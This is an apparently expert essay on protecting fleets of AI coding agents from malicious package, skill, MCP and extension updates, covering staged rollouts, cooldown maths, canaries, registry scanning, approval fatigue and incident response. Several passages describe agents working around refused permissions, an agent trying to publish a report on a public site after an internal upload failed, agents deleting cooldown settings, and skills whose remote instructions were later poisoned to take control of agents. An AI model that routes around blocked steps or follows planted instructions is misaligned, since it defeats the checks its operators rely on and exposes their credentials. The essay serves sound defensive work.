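CrowdStrike is a security company whose monitoring program, the Falcon sensor, runs on its customers' computers and receives new detection rules over the internet. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released faulty rules that crashed Windows machines. It withdrew them 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices ran critical services.

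This was an accident caused by a small programming error. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new rules needed 21 input values, but the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier tests had allowed any value in the 21st field, so the sensor had never tried to read it. Four earlier rule sets of the same type had worked, which made the company more confident in the new rules.

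CrowdStrike already released its sensor software in stages, starting with its own staff and early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent the detection rules to every online machine without those stages. If the company had first sent them to 1% of the affected machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The crashes came almost immediately, so sending the rules to even a few dozen machines would probably have revealed the fault.

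Withdrawing the file helped only machines that had not yet received it. According to CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), some machines kept crashing before they could download the corrected file, and people had to repair those by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the sensors to be back online.

CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a canary group first and then to successively larger groups, known as rings. It pauses after each step to collect data, and it can roll the rules back. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can set different schedules for test systems, workstations and critical machines, or keep a machine on one version of the rules. The sensor can also detect repeated crashes and switch the machine to a safe mode.

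Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had the same gap. It released software gradually, but it says two faulty configuration changes in late 2025 reached its whole network within seconds. Both caused global outages. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, most configuration changes now go out gradually too, with automatic rollback. For one of Cloudflare's main services, customers on the free plan get changes first.

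An organisation that stages package updates could leave a similar gap if its agents still update themselves immediately. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a 2026 study of the instructions that coding agents send to their models, counted 1,911 npm releases of just five agents, including Claude Code and Codex.

### Spreading installs over 14 days

A registry such as npm doesn't decide who installs what, so a phased rollout has to run on the users' side. In 2026, Scott Takes' *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* proposed a way to do this without central coordination, partly in response to the free-rider problem. It argues that with ordinary cooldowns, the first to install an update are often developers in Asia and Australia, because many automatic jobs run at midnight UTC, when their working day has begun. The malicious axios versions appeared shortly after midnight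 UTC.

Under the proposal, each project calculates its own wait for each new version:

wait = 14 days × √h

Here h is a number between 0 and 1 that each project computes by hashing its own identifier with details such as the package's name and version. A hash looks random but is always the same for the same input, so a project's wait for a given version is fixed, while waits vary across projects.

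A project may install a version t days after its release if 14 × √h is at most t, or equivalently if h is at most (t/14)². Since h is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the share of projects that may install by then is (t/14)². After three hours, or 0.125 days, that share is (0.125/14)², or about 0.00008. If a million projects use the package and each installs as soon as it may, a malicious version removed after three hours reaches about 80 of them. If the installs were spread evenly over 14 days, it would reach a share of 0.125/14, or about 8,900 projects.

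The drawback is that most users wait a long time. After seven days, only (7/14)², or a quarter, of the projects may install the version, and the average wait is 9.3 days. The square root in the formula favours late adoption, although the post says the opposite. A comment in the sample code, quad's *A spike for phased updates from npm*, describes the effect correctly. In the post's example, one application installs a release after four hours, which would happen to only about one project in 7,000.

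With 25 security fixes a year, the number used in Savio's cost model, the average wait would leave a service's flaws unpatched for a combined total of about 233 days a year, compared with 75 under a three-day cooldown. The post accepts that security fixes need a different policy.

The next table compares the proposal with other methods. It assumes a million projects that install as soon as they may.

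| Method | Projects reached if removal takes 3 hours | 20 hours | 60 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over 14 days | 8,900 | 59,500 | 179,000 |
| 14 days × √h | 80 | 3,500 | 32,000 |
| Ubuntu's schedule, if nothing stops it | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| One-day cooldown for everyone | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Three-day cooldown for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A three-day cooldown does better in every column if scanners find the malware without any victims. In an online discussion of *Dependency cooldowns are unfair*, one reader predicted that users would move to a late phase because it is safer, leaving fewer people in the early ones. Phasing is most useful for problems that appear only when people run the new version, including ordinary bugs.

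The proposal alone gives weak protection to an organisation with many projects. If 500 of its projects use the package, the chance that at least one installs a malicious version is 4% if the version is removed after three hours and 92% if it is removed after a day. Adding a fixed cooldown before the rollout begins would avoid most of this risk.

### Ubuntu's phased updates

Ubuntu, a Linux distribution, has used a similar method for years. According to Ubuntu's *Phased updates*, an update starts with 10% of machines and reaches another 10% every six hours, so it is available to everyone after 54 hours. Each machine has a number between 0 and 100 and installs the update once the current percentage is above that number. The machine derives the number from its own ID and the package's name and version, so different machines go first each time.

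Unlike the 14-day proposal, Ubuntu's schedule depends on what happens to the early machines. If the crash rate rises or a new type of error appears, the percentage of users offered the update drops to zero and the remaining machines don't install it. On 7 October 2026, Ubuntu's public report showed an update to dnsmasq, a networking program, at 30% of users on one Ubuntu release and 20% on another.

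This method may not stagger updates across agents that run in containers. Klode (2021) explains in *Phased updates in APT in 21.04* that it doesn't apply to first-time installs of a package or to machines without an ID. An agent that starts in an empty container may meet both conditions. Containers copied from one image can also share an ID, in which case they all update together.

The number must also stay the same when a machine tries again. The Launchpad bug report *Phased update support does not give idempotent answer* describes an Ubuntu update tool that included the current time in the calculation and so drew a new number at every check. With the threshold at 10%, a machine that checks ten times would have a 65% chance of getting the update. Under the 14-day proposal, an agent that gives each new project a different name would also get a new number for each one.

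Attackers can also get extra chances at a short wait by publishing more versions, because the sample code calculates a separate wait for each one. Within three hours, a worm that published 100 versions of one package would reach about 7,900 of the million projects instead of 80. Using the same wait for all versions of a package published on the same day would prevent this. The code also uses the project's public name as its identifier by default, so an attacker could work out which projects will install a release early. For this reason, the code includes a recommendation to use a secret identifier.

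A rollout controlled by the package's author would have a different weakness, because an attacker who took over the author's account would control it too. In *Gradual rollouts and urgent updates of crates.io releases*, a Rust developer suggested letting authors mark a release as risky, so that it spreads slowly, or as urgent. Another participant worried that the urgent label could be abused, and an attacker would probably use it to spread a malicious release faster.

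### How many installs it takes to notice a problem

If each install has a probability p of revealing a problem, the chance that n independent installs all miss it is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one reveals it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, 300 installs give a chance of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. When p is small, a 95% chance takes roughly 3/p installs.

| Chance that one install reveals the problem (p) | Installs needed for a 95% chance |
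|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If only users can reveal the problem, slower adoption also delays its discovery. The comparison between 80 and 8,900 projects leaves out this delay because it assumes that the malicious version is removed after three hours either way. If p is 1% and there are a million projects, the 300th install comes after six minutes under the even spread but after 5.8 hours under the 14-day proposal. If removal then takes another two hours, the malicious version reaches about 6,250 projects under the even spread and 540 under the proposal. The proposal still does better, but by a factor of about 12 instead of 112. For a package with only 1,000 users, the 300th install would take more than a week under the proposal.

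When an organisation runs its own canaries, p depends mainly on what it measures. Google's *Canarying Releases* recommends comparing the canary with a control group that stays on the old version, using at most about a dozen measurements, such as failed requests and response times. Such measurements work well for faults that break or slow down a service. Even so, the navigation company Waze estimated that canary releases could prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*.

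Malware that copies a password file and sends it to a server causes no failed requests, and the project's tests still pass. With ordinary measurements, p for such a theft could be 0.1% or less, and few organisations can spare the 3,000 machines they would then need as canaries.

Decoy credentials can raise p considerably. These are fake passwords and keys that give access to nothing and trigger an alarm when somebody tries them. They should sit where malware looks for real credentials but where no task would lead the agent to use them, or the agent may set off the alarm. A thief may wait days before trying a stolen key, so the decoys should stay active after the rollout ends.

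Outbound monitoring can give an earlier warning by recording which servers each canary contacts and what it sends. A package that contacts an unknown server during installation is easy to spot. But a list of approved servers isn't enough, because the malware in the Nx packages uploaded stolen data to GitHub, which most coding agents use. The monitoring also has to detect unusual actions on approved servers, such as creating a public repository.

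Canaries should also resemble the machines they protect. Some worms skip build servers, so a canary that resembles one may not detect them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug, released in March 2026 in the company's own coding agent, that affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A canary that runs a two-minute test in a fresh container would never have triggered it. Automated tests and internal use both missed the bug, and Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the same build as the public.

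### Why identical agents fail together

The canary formula assumes that installs are independent, but agents in one fleet often run the same model with the same instructions on copies of the same machine. If malware activates on only 1% of configurations and all 300 canaries share one configuration, the chance of noticing it is 1%, not the 95% calculated from the formula. If a fault affects every machine, a single canary is enough to reveal it.

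Agents can also make the same bad decision at the same time. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this "monoculture collapse" and warns that a single malicious prompt could affect every agent built on the same model. A fake advisory that gets one agent to install a package could get the whole fleet to install it, and agreement among the agents would be little evidence that the advisory is real.

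A standard formula gives the number of independent agents that N correlated ones are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always fail together. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured a ρ of 0.70 between copies of one model. Ten such agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more made almost no difference. These were small models answering factual questions, so ρ may be quite different for agents that install packages.

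Using several models helps, but only somewhat. Mixing two model families lowered ρ to about 0.40 in the same study, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent ones. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write 48 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Combining three versions by majority vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

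Studies disagree about whether buying models from different companies is enough to avoid shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same company and among larger models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that capability mattered more than company in simulated financial markets, where two strong models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. The most capable models, which organisations are most likely to choose, may therefore make many of the same errors.

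Staggering installs protects more reliably than mixing models, because agents that would all make the same mistake can't make it before their turn to install. Software outside the agents has to set the schedule. If a language model also reviews the canaries' behaviour, it should at least be a different model from the one it watches. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model tends to overlook flaws it would produce itself.

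### A rollout procedure for a fleet of agents

The schedule below is for 500 agents. Every two days, the organisation collects all new versions that are at least one day old and tests them as a single batch, with one lockfile per project. Google strongly advises against running several canaries at once because their effects can mix. The agents' own software should stay unchanged during the rollout for the same reason.

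| Group | Start | Agents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immediately | 10 canaries with decoys and no real credentials | Detect theft and obvious faults |
| 2 | After 12 hours | 25 agents with little access | Test the batch on real work |
| 3 | After 24 hours | 100 agents of all types | Find faults that depend on the task or machine |
| 4 | After 48 hours | The other 365 | Complete the rollout |

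These numbers are a starting point and have not been optimized through testing. Ten independent canaries have a 95% chance of revealing a problem only if each one's chance of revealing it, p, is at least 26%. For theft, that is realistic only with decoys and outbound monitoring. The canaries should differ in operating system, settings and type of task.

The last group effectively has a three-day cooldown. A malicious release that stayed up for 2.5 days, the longest known time in Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, could still have reached the 135 agents in the first three groups. A typical malicious release, which stayed up for three hours, would have been gone before the batch began.

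Each stage of a rollout should require a minimum amount of use as well as a waiting period. Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* reports that Amazon's cloud division waits at least one hour after the first machine and 12 hours after the first region, and also requires a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests. For agents, the requirement could be that every canary installs the batch, builds a project, runs its tests and completes several ordinary tasks. For a verified urgent fix, an organisation could shorten the first step to an hour and finish the rollout the same day.

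The rollout should stop automatically if any of these things happens:

- Somebody uses a decoy credential.
- A canary contacts a new server, publishes a package or creates a repository, and the control group does not.
- The registry removes or quarantines a version in the batch, or a trusted scanner flags it.
- Builds or tasks fail clearly more often than in the control group.
- A machine stops sending data. A crashed machine can't report its own crash, and malware may switch off the monitoring.

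Some of these alarms will be false, but a pause of a few hours does little harm compared with a breach. A person should decide whether to resume.

Dividing a rollout into more groups exposes fewer agents at each step but can make a problem harder to diagnose. At Anthropic, for example, three faulty changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline in quality. Surfing Complexity's *The hidden trade-offs of fine-grained progressive rollouts* (2025) favors a few large groups, such as geographical regions, because monitoring tools can usually separate the data from each group.

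### Stopping and rolling back

After an alarm, the organisation should block the suspect version at its registry proxy so that no other agent can install it. It should also disconnect the machines that already have it and copy their disks for investigation.

It's safer to replace each of those machines with a clean copy made before the rollout and then apply the old lockfile, because malware can install itself where restoring the lockfile alone won't remove it. The organisation should then check which version each machine is running, because withdrawing a bad version doesn't always remove it, as the AsyncAPI extension showed. Rolling back also undoes any security fixes in the batch, so those need a separate rollout.

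Rollback works well for a bug because the old version usually restores the old behaviour, but it can't recover a password or publishing key that the malware has already sent to an attacker. A canary that holds only decoy credentials exposes nothing valuable, but any real credential on an affected agent needs replacing, even if the malicious version ran for only a few seconds.

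## Making delays hold for agents, skills and extensions

A team can set a three-day cooldown in a project's settings file and still install a package published ten minutes ago, because the setting doesn't apply to installs run outside the project. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* gives the example of someone who ran a single `pip install litellm` outside their project during the LiteLLM attack, when pip would have fetched the malware.

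In their ordinary work, coding agents try out a package in an empty folder, build a container, or run a tool once with npx, a command that downloads an npm package and runs it. Schneider (2026) points out in *Dependency cooldowns* that these installs never go through update bots.

### Where to enforce the wait

| Place | How an agent could miss the setting | How an agent could change it |
|---|---|---|
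| Project settings file | By working in another folder or starting a new project | By editing the file |
| User account | By working in a container or on a build server, where a different account applies | By editing the file, or overriding it with a command option |
| Container image | By working outside the container or building on another image | By editing the build file or the settings inside the container |
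| Company registry proxy | By downloading from the public registry, GitHub or an extension marketplace | Only with an administrator's credentials |
| Network rules | By downloading from a site that the rules allow | Only with an administrator's credentials |

Setting the delay in a project file is the easiest way to start. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) puts the setting in `.npmrc` for npm, `pnpm-workspace.yaml` for pnpm and `.yarnrc.yml` for Yarn. However, an agent that can edit the repository can usually delete the setting.

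Agents sometimes look for ways around obstacles. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study, one participant refused several permission requests and the agent carried on with a different approach. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automated check stopped it. An agent that can't install a new version from npm might similarly fetch the same code from GitHub.

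A cooldown set for the whole user account covers one-off installs in any folder, but npm lets a project's settings file override it. It also doesn't apply when the agent works somewhere other than the developer's laptop. *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) describes an agent that has to fix a failed build in a temporary sandbox. The agent regenerates the lockfile from loose version ranges, which brings in new releases. Putting the cooldown in the sandbox's container image would prevent that, unless the agent edits the image's build file.

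A registry proxy can hide versions younger than three days from every folder, account and container that downloads through it. The network also has to block direct downloads from npm and PyPI, or an agent could bypass the proxy by using the default registry address. Network rules alone can't enforce the delay, because they filter traffic by destination and can't check a package's age.

A proxy combined with network rules is therefore the best choice for a fleet of agents. Settings on each machine are still worth having for laptops that leave the company network, but they need testing because, as Schneider warns, pip's cooldown may silently do nothing behind a mirror that omits upload times.

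### Updates without a dependable release date

The proxy can check a package's age because npm and PyPI record when each version was published. Agents also load many things that have no such record.

**Skills.** A skill is a folder with a text file of instructions for an agent, and often scripts for the agent to run. Most skills come from Git repositories. According to *skills registry threat models* (2026), a skill's "version" usually means whatever the repository's default branch contains when the agent's software fetches it. Git takes the date of each commit (a saved change) from the committer's own computer, so an attacker can backdate a commit. A dependable cooldown would have to start when a registry or the company first received the commit.

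Many programs that load skills update them at the next launch without asking the user again. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user's original approval is tied to the skill's identity, not its contents, so the approval still applies after the skill changes.

Some skills can turn malicious without any change to their files. In June 2026, researchers at AIR Security distributed a skill that sent agents to an outside documentation page. They put harmful instructions on that page only after the skill passed review, and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. The same group scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822, about 12%, rely on outside instructions that somebody could change in this way. Neither a cooldown on the skill's files nor a hash of them would detect such a change.

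**MCP servers** are programs that give an agent tools, such as database access, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. If the agent's settings use npx to start a server without specifying a version number, a restart can download a new release. A proxy can delay that download, but not changes to a server that runs on another company's machines, because the operator can replace the program without publishing anything.

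**Editor extensions.** VS Code 1.123, released in June 2026, waits two hours before automatically installing an extension update, which is longer than the Nx Console attack lasted. Users can extend the wait up to six hours, but it doesn't apply when someone clicks "Update" or installs an extension for the first time. Updates from publishers that Microsoft trusts, including GitHub, OpenAI and Microsoft itself, also skip the wait. Schneider objects to that exemption because attackers had published malicious versions of an official Microsoft package on PyPI weeks earlier. He recommends turning off automatic updates and having someone review pending ones each week, which takes most teams about 15 minutes.

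**Tags on build actions.** On 24 June 2026, an attacker moved 23 version tags of a widely used GitHub action, codfish/semantic-release-action, to a single malicious commit. Every project that referred to the action by one of those tags ran the malicious code at its next build. A cooldown on new versions would not have delayed the code, because nobody had published a new version.

Referring to an action by its full commit hash prevents this, because a hash always identifies the same contents, but the chosen commit must itself be safe. After attackers moved tags belonging to the security scanner Trivy in March, update bots proposed the malicious commits' hashes and some projects accepted them, according to StepSecurity's Varun Sharma, quoted by ReversingLabs. Those projects then leaked secrets at every build, even though they were pinning actions to hashes as recommended. Schneider suggests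 checking that a pinned commit matches a real branch or tag in the original repository. This check works better after the maintainers have restored their tags, because until then the malicious commit has a tag.

**Repository settings.** Coding agents and editors read settings from the folder they open, and some of those settings can start programs. Li and colleagues describe a flaw in Claude Code that let a malicious repository run commands before the user saw the dialog asking whether to trust the folder. Anthropic has fixed the flaw. In June 2026 a worm added malicious settings files to Microsoft's repositories. The files stole credentials when someone opened the folder in an AI coding tool or VS Code. GitHub disabled 73 repositories.

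Such settings files arrive with a download of the latest source code, which has no release age either. The trust dialog is a weak safeguard because people see it with every new project and click through it. It is safer for an agent to open unfamiliar repositories in a container without credentials, and for a person to review any change to the settings files.

### The deferred dependency case

In January 2026 the security company SafeDep demonstrated how a skill could pass an honest review and deliver malware later. SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* uses a made-up skill that formats code files:

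1. The skill's instructions tell the agent to run a short Python script with uv.
2. A comment at the top of the script lists a package called halo4 as a dependency, without a version number.
3. A reviewer reads the instructions and the script, and perhaps halo4 too. All of them are harmless, so the reviewer approves the skill.
4. The attacker publishes a malicious version of halo4 on PyPI.
5. The next time the agent formats a file, uv creates a temporary environment, downloads the latest halo4 and runs it with the agent's permissions.

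A reviewer couldn't have found the malware at step 3 because it didn't exist yet. Checking the skill's files again after step 4 would not have revealed it either, because those files never change.

Li and colleagues conclude that the attack is undetectable at review. Reviewers can't detect the malware, but they can see that the script is missing a version number. A reviewer or a simple automatic check could reject any script that doesn't name exact versions. The script also needs a lockfile to pin halo4's own dependencies.

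A cooldown would help only if it applied to the temporary environment. Setting the environment variable `UV_EXCLUDE_NEWER` for the agent's account would ensure that, as would a proxy. But few people watch a package that only one obscure skill uses, so a malicious release could go unnoticed until the cooldown ends. Pinning is therefore the stronger defence here.

### What skill and MCP registries do in late 2026

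Several skill registries now scan for malware. OpenClaw says the malware-scanning service VirusTotal checks every skill published on ClawHub, its skill marketplace. According to TechInformed's *openclaw adds virustotal scanning for clawhub skills*, ClawHub approves skills that get a "benign" verdict, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also planned to rescan all active skills daily. This could catch a skill that turns malicious after approval, but only if the malware is in the files VirusTotal scans.

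The marketplace skills.sh publishes audits by the security companies Gen, Socket and Snyk. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* explains that the site hides flagged skills from its search results and warns anyone who opens one directly. These audits can miss malware. In late November 2026, one malicious skill was still listed on the site with three passing audits, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). It was one of the fake copies of popular skills that an attacker had been publishing since July.

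Anthropic has scanned skills and plugins in its own marketplace since August, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which requires at least 20 seats. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that smaller customers have to read the code themselves.

The official MCP Registry verifies that publishers own the names they use and hosts descriptions of their servers, but leaves code scanning to others, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. Under its *moderation policy*, the registry removes malware and spam but not servers with security flaws. A removed server's entry stays readable with the status "deleted", and marketplaces that copy the registry decide whether to drop it.

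Delays are much less common than scanning. According to *skills registry threat models*, most skill registries made new versions available immediately as of June 2026. Package managers had begun to adopt delays of one to three days, but these were "not yet common" for skills. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that skills need an upload queue even more than packages do, because telling a language model to be careful with recent uploads offers no protection.

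Removing a malicious skill has the same limits as removing a package, and some extra ones. In July 2026, attackers copied existing skills and added credential-stealing code later. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* puts downloads of these skills at 1.7 million. Li and colleagues report that the hosting platforms removed them within 12 hours of being told. Copies survived in other repositories and on users' machines, because a skill is a folder of files and nothing checks with the registry before an agent uses it. Deleting the folder may not be enough either. Unit 42 found ClawHub skills that had set up scheduled tasks, which kept the attackers' connection open after the user removed the skill.

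### A minimum configuration for agents

Most of these channels have no built-in delay, so an organisation has to control what its agents can load and what a malicious version could steal.

| Measure | In practice | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A wait of one to three days | The registry proxy enforces it, and network rules block other routes to the registries | An attack stays undetected for longer |
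| Pinned versions | Agents install from the lockfile, for example with `npm ci`. Skills and build actions have full commit hashes, and MCP servers have exact versions | The pinned version is itself malicious |
| Install scripts off | npm 12 blocks them by default. For pip, `--only-binary :all:` avoids running a package's setup file | The malware runs when a program loads the package |
| Short-lived credentials | Tokens expire within an hour or so and cover only the current task | Malware uses a token before it expires |
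| No publishing rights | A separate build system stages releases, and a maintainer approves them | The agent adds malicious code to the project, and the maintainer approves it |
| A person approves new packages | Agents can install anything on an approved list and ask for additions | An approved package gets a malicious update |

`npm ci` fails instead of rewriting a lockfile that doesn't match the manifest, so an agent can't pick up new versions by accident. Updates then happen in a separate job that applies the cooldown. A skill may install software through several package managers, and turning off install scripts in npm doesn't affect the others.

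Short-lived credentials reduce the damage from theft but don't prevent it. In the TanStack attack, the malware took a short-lived token from a build server's memory and used it to publish packages within minutes. Removing publishing rights from agents' machines is a stronger measure because a package worm needs those rights to spread. Limiting which sites a machine can contact also helps, but it may not stop malware that sends stolen data through GitHub, as the codfish malware and the malware in the Nx packages did.

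*package security defenses for ai agents* (2026) recommends the same approved list and human review for packages, and says that MCP servers, skills and plugins carry the same risks as npm packages. An organisation could extend the list to all three by keeping its own reviewed copies and having agents load only those.

### Approval fatigue

People are poor at checking frequent requests, which weakens the simpler option of having a person approve every install. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the prompts are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test for carelessness, the company had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and put a clearly dangerous command in one of the prompts. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or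 more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer. Anthropic also used the results to promote its alternative, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline during a session fits other evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user approval played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched to automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

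Many careful programmers also approve agents' actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% often approve at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents did so more often than those who didn't (70% against 43%), so warnings alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

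Even an attentive person can't tell from a prompt to run `npm install axios` whether the newest version is genuine or malicious, and neither can an automated check that sees only the command. The cooldown should handle updates, leaving people to decide whether the project needs an unfamiliar package.

This also reduces the number of approval requests. Bloom Security's upper figure is nearly 350 installs a month on a developer's machine, so approving each one would mean about 17 prompts per working day. Requiring approval only for packages new to the organisation would mean fewer than two, if they made up one install in ten. People also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission requests, although they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

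The delay to agents' work is harder to measure. Anthropic says users of its automatic mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which gives a rough idea of how much approval prompts slow work. However, the users who chose that mode may already have been more productive. A cooldown rarely stops an agent, because the package manager usually finds a suitable older version.

Automatic checks before installation take little machine time but can wear out the people who review the warnings. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes scanning 107 skills, plugins and sets of settings at a small firm. The scanner needed about 3.5 seconds per skill and blocked nine of ten malicious skills that the firm had planted as a test. It also raised 276 serious warnings about the existing files. None of these turned out to be malicious, and 97.5% were false alarms. Reading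 them all at a minute each would take more than four and a half hours. The firm now gets alerts only for findings that nobody has reviewed.

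## Responding after a malicious version has run

Once a malicious version has run on a machine, a cooldown can no longer help, and deleting the package doesn't undo the theft. The organisation has to stop the malware from spreading, cancel every credential it could have stolen and find out what the attackers did with them.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current guidance of NIST, the US standards agency. It divides the work after detection into Respond, which includes analysing, containing and removing the threat, and Recover, which restores normal operation. The guidance covers all kinds of incident and lets each organisation set its own time limits. When NIST published the previous version in 2012, organisations usually finished responding and recovering within a day or two, but recovery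 now often takes weeks or months.

### A time budget

The suggested time limits below are for an organisation whose agents install packages, and they run from the first credible alarm. The early ones are short because ChainDrop, the keyv worm of August 2026, reached a second owner's package within three minutes.

| Step | Time limit | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop further installs | 5 minutes | Block the version at the registry proxy |
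| 2. Pause agents and build jobs | 10 minutes | Freeze running jobs and start no new ones |
| 3. Find affected machines | 30 minutes for a first list, a day for a full one | Search download logs, lockfiles and disks |
| 4. Isolate them | 5 minutes after finding each one | Cut the network connection but leave the power on |
| 5. Preserve evidence | An hour for memory and the malware's files, a day for whole disks | Copy everything before cleaning anything |
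| 6. Replace credentials | An hour for publishing credentials, a day for the rest | Cancel the old ones, working from a clean machine |
| 7. Check what the attackers did | An hour for published packages, a week for other records | Compare releases and logins with what staff remember doing |
| 8. Rebuild | From the second day | Start again from clean images |

Blocking the malicious version comes first because one change at the proxy protects every machine that hasn't installed it yet. Someone has to keep updating the block, since the list of bad versions can grow for a day or more during a worm outbreak.

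Pausing an agent means starting no new sessions and freezing its container or virtual machine, which preserves the malware's memory as evidence. In *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, Kurmi (2026) found that the May 2026 worm behind the TanStack attack adds settings files that run the malware again whenever someone starts Claude Code in the project or opens its folder in VS Code. Restarting a stuck agent in the same folder could therefore reinfect the machine.

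These settings files also make affected machines harder to find. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) notes that a search for people who ran npm's install command would miss anyone who only opened an infected repository, including a security engineer investigating the attack or an AI agent asked to look at it. Few of the people who installed keyv had chosen it. ESLint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript code, depends on it through two other packages.

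The search should include containers that no longer exist. An agent may have finished its task and deleted its container hours ago, but the attackers still have any credentials it held.

### Why isolation comes before revocation

Security teams usually revoke a stolen credential as soon as they learn of the theft. With some of the 2026 worms, revoking it could destroy the victim's files. These worms install a background program that tries the stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds. If GitHub rejects the token, the program runs a command supplied by the attackers. If nothing happens for 24 hours, the program deletes itself.

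Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* reproduces the code that the May worm uses to delete the user's home directory. Kurmi's analysis found that the worm also creates an npm token whose description threatens to wipe the owner's computer if anyone revokes the token. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* describes the same trap in a reusable set of attack tools, so it will probably appear again.

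Microsoft's *CHAINDROP supply chain compromise* confirms that ChainDrop contains a token monitor with a destructive command, but only on one conditional path through the code. Infinum likewise links the May trap to developers whose GitHub accounts belong to no organisation. Many infected machines may therefore have no trap. Marinho says the attackers can change ChainDrop's command remotely, so responders can't know what it will do. These analyses show what the code can do, but not how often it has deleted files. Disconnecting a machine does little harm, however, so it makes sense to assume that the trap is there.

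Disconnecting the machine does not trigger this trap, because the program reacts only to a rejection from GitHub and an isolated machine receives no response. The connection has to fail completely, though. If a company's web filter returns its own error page for blocked requests, the program could treat that page as a rejection.

Other worms have different triggers. Datadog Security Labs found that Shai-Hulud 2.0, the worm of November 2025, tries to delete the home directory if it can neither spread nor send out data. Isolating the machine while the worm is still running could cause this. Microsoft describes another variant that deletes files when it detects activity involving a decoy token. Freezing a virtual machine before disconnecting it avoids all these triggers, because the malware can't react while frozen. Laptops are harder to freeze, but disconnecting them is still the better choice,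 because file deletion, unlike the theft of a key, can be undone with a backup.

In May, Infinum first messaged all its engineers, telling them not to revoke tokens or stop suspicious programs on their own machines. It then used its device management system to scan every machine for traces of the malware, instead of asking people to check their own. The scan found no infections, so Infinum never had to test the rest of its plan.

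How long to wait before revoking the token is less clear. Marinho would remove the malware first, and Kurmi would at least copy the disk first. During the wait, the attackers can use the token from their own computers. By Marinho's explanation, an isolated machine can't detect a revocation, so the organisation can revoke a token as soon as every machine that holds it is offline, and copy the disks afterwards. Those machines need to stay offline until somebody rebuilds them, because the trap could go off when they reconnect.

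The hardest case is a token that may also be on an infected machine nobody has found. If the token can publish a widely used package, waiting more than an hour to revoke it is difficult to justify. ChainDrop reached at least eight other owners' packages in 64 minutes. A new malicious release can also do far more harm than a wiped laptop.

Secrets used only on build servers need less caution, and Kurmi advises replacing them immediately. According to Microsoft, ChainDrop runs only within the build job on those servers, but keeps running in the background on a developer's machine after the installation.

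### Copies that outlast a takedown

*Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) studied malicious packages for the programming language Go. Go packages, called modules, are usually hosted on GitHub, but programmers normally download them through a public proxy run by Google. The proxy keeps a copy of each version so that old projects still build.

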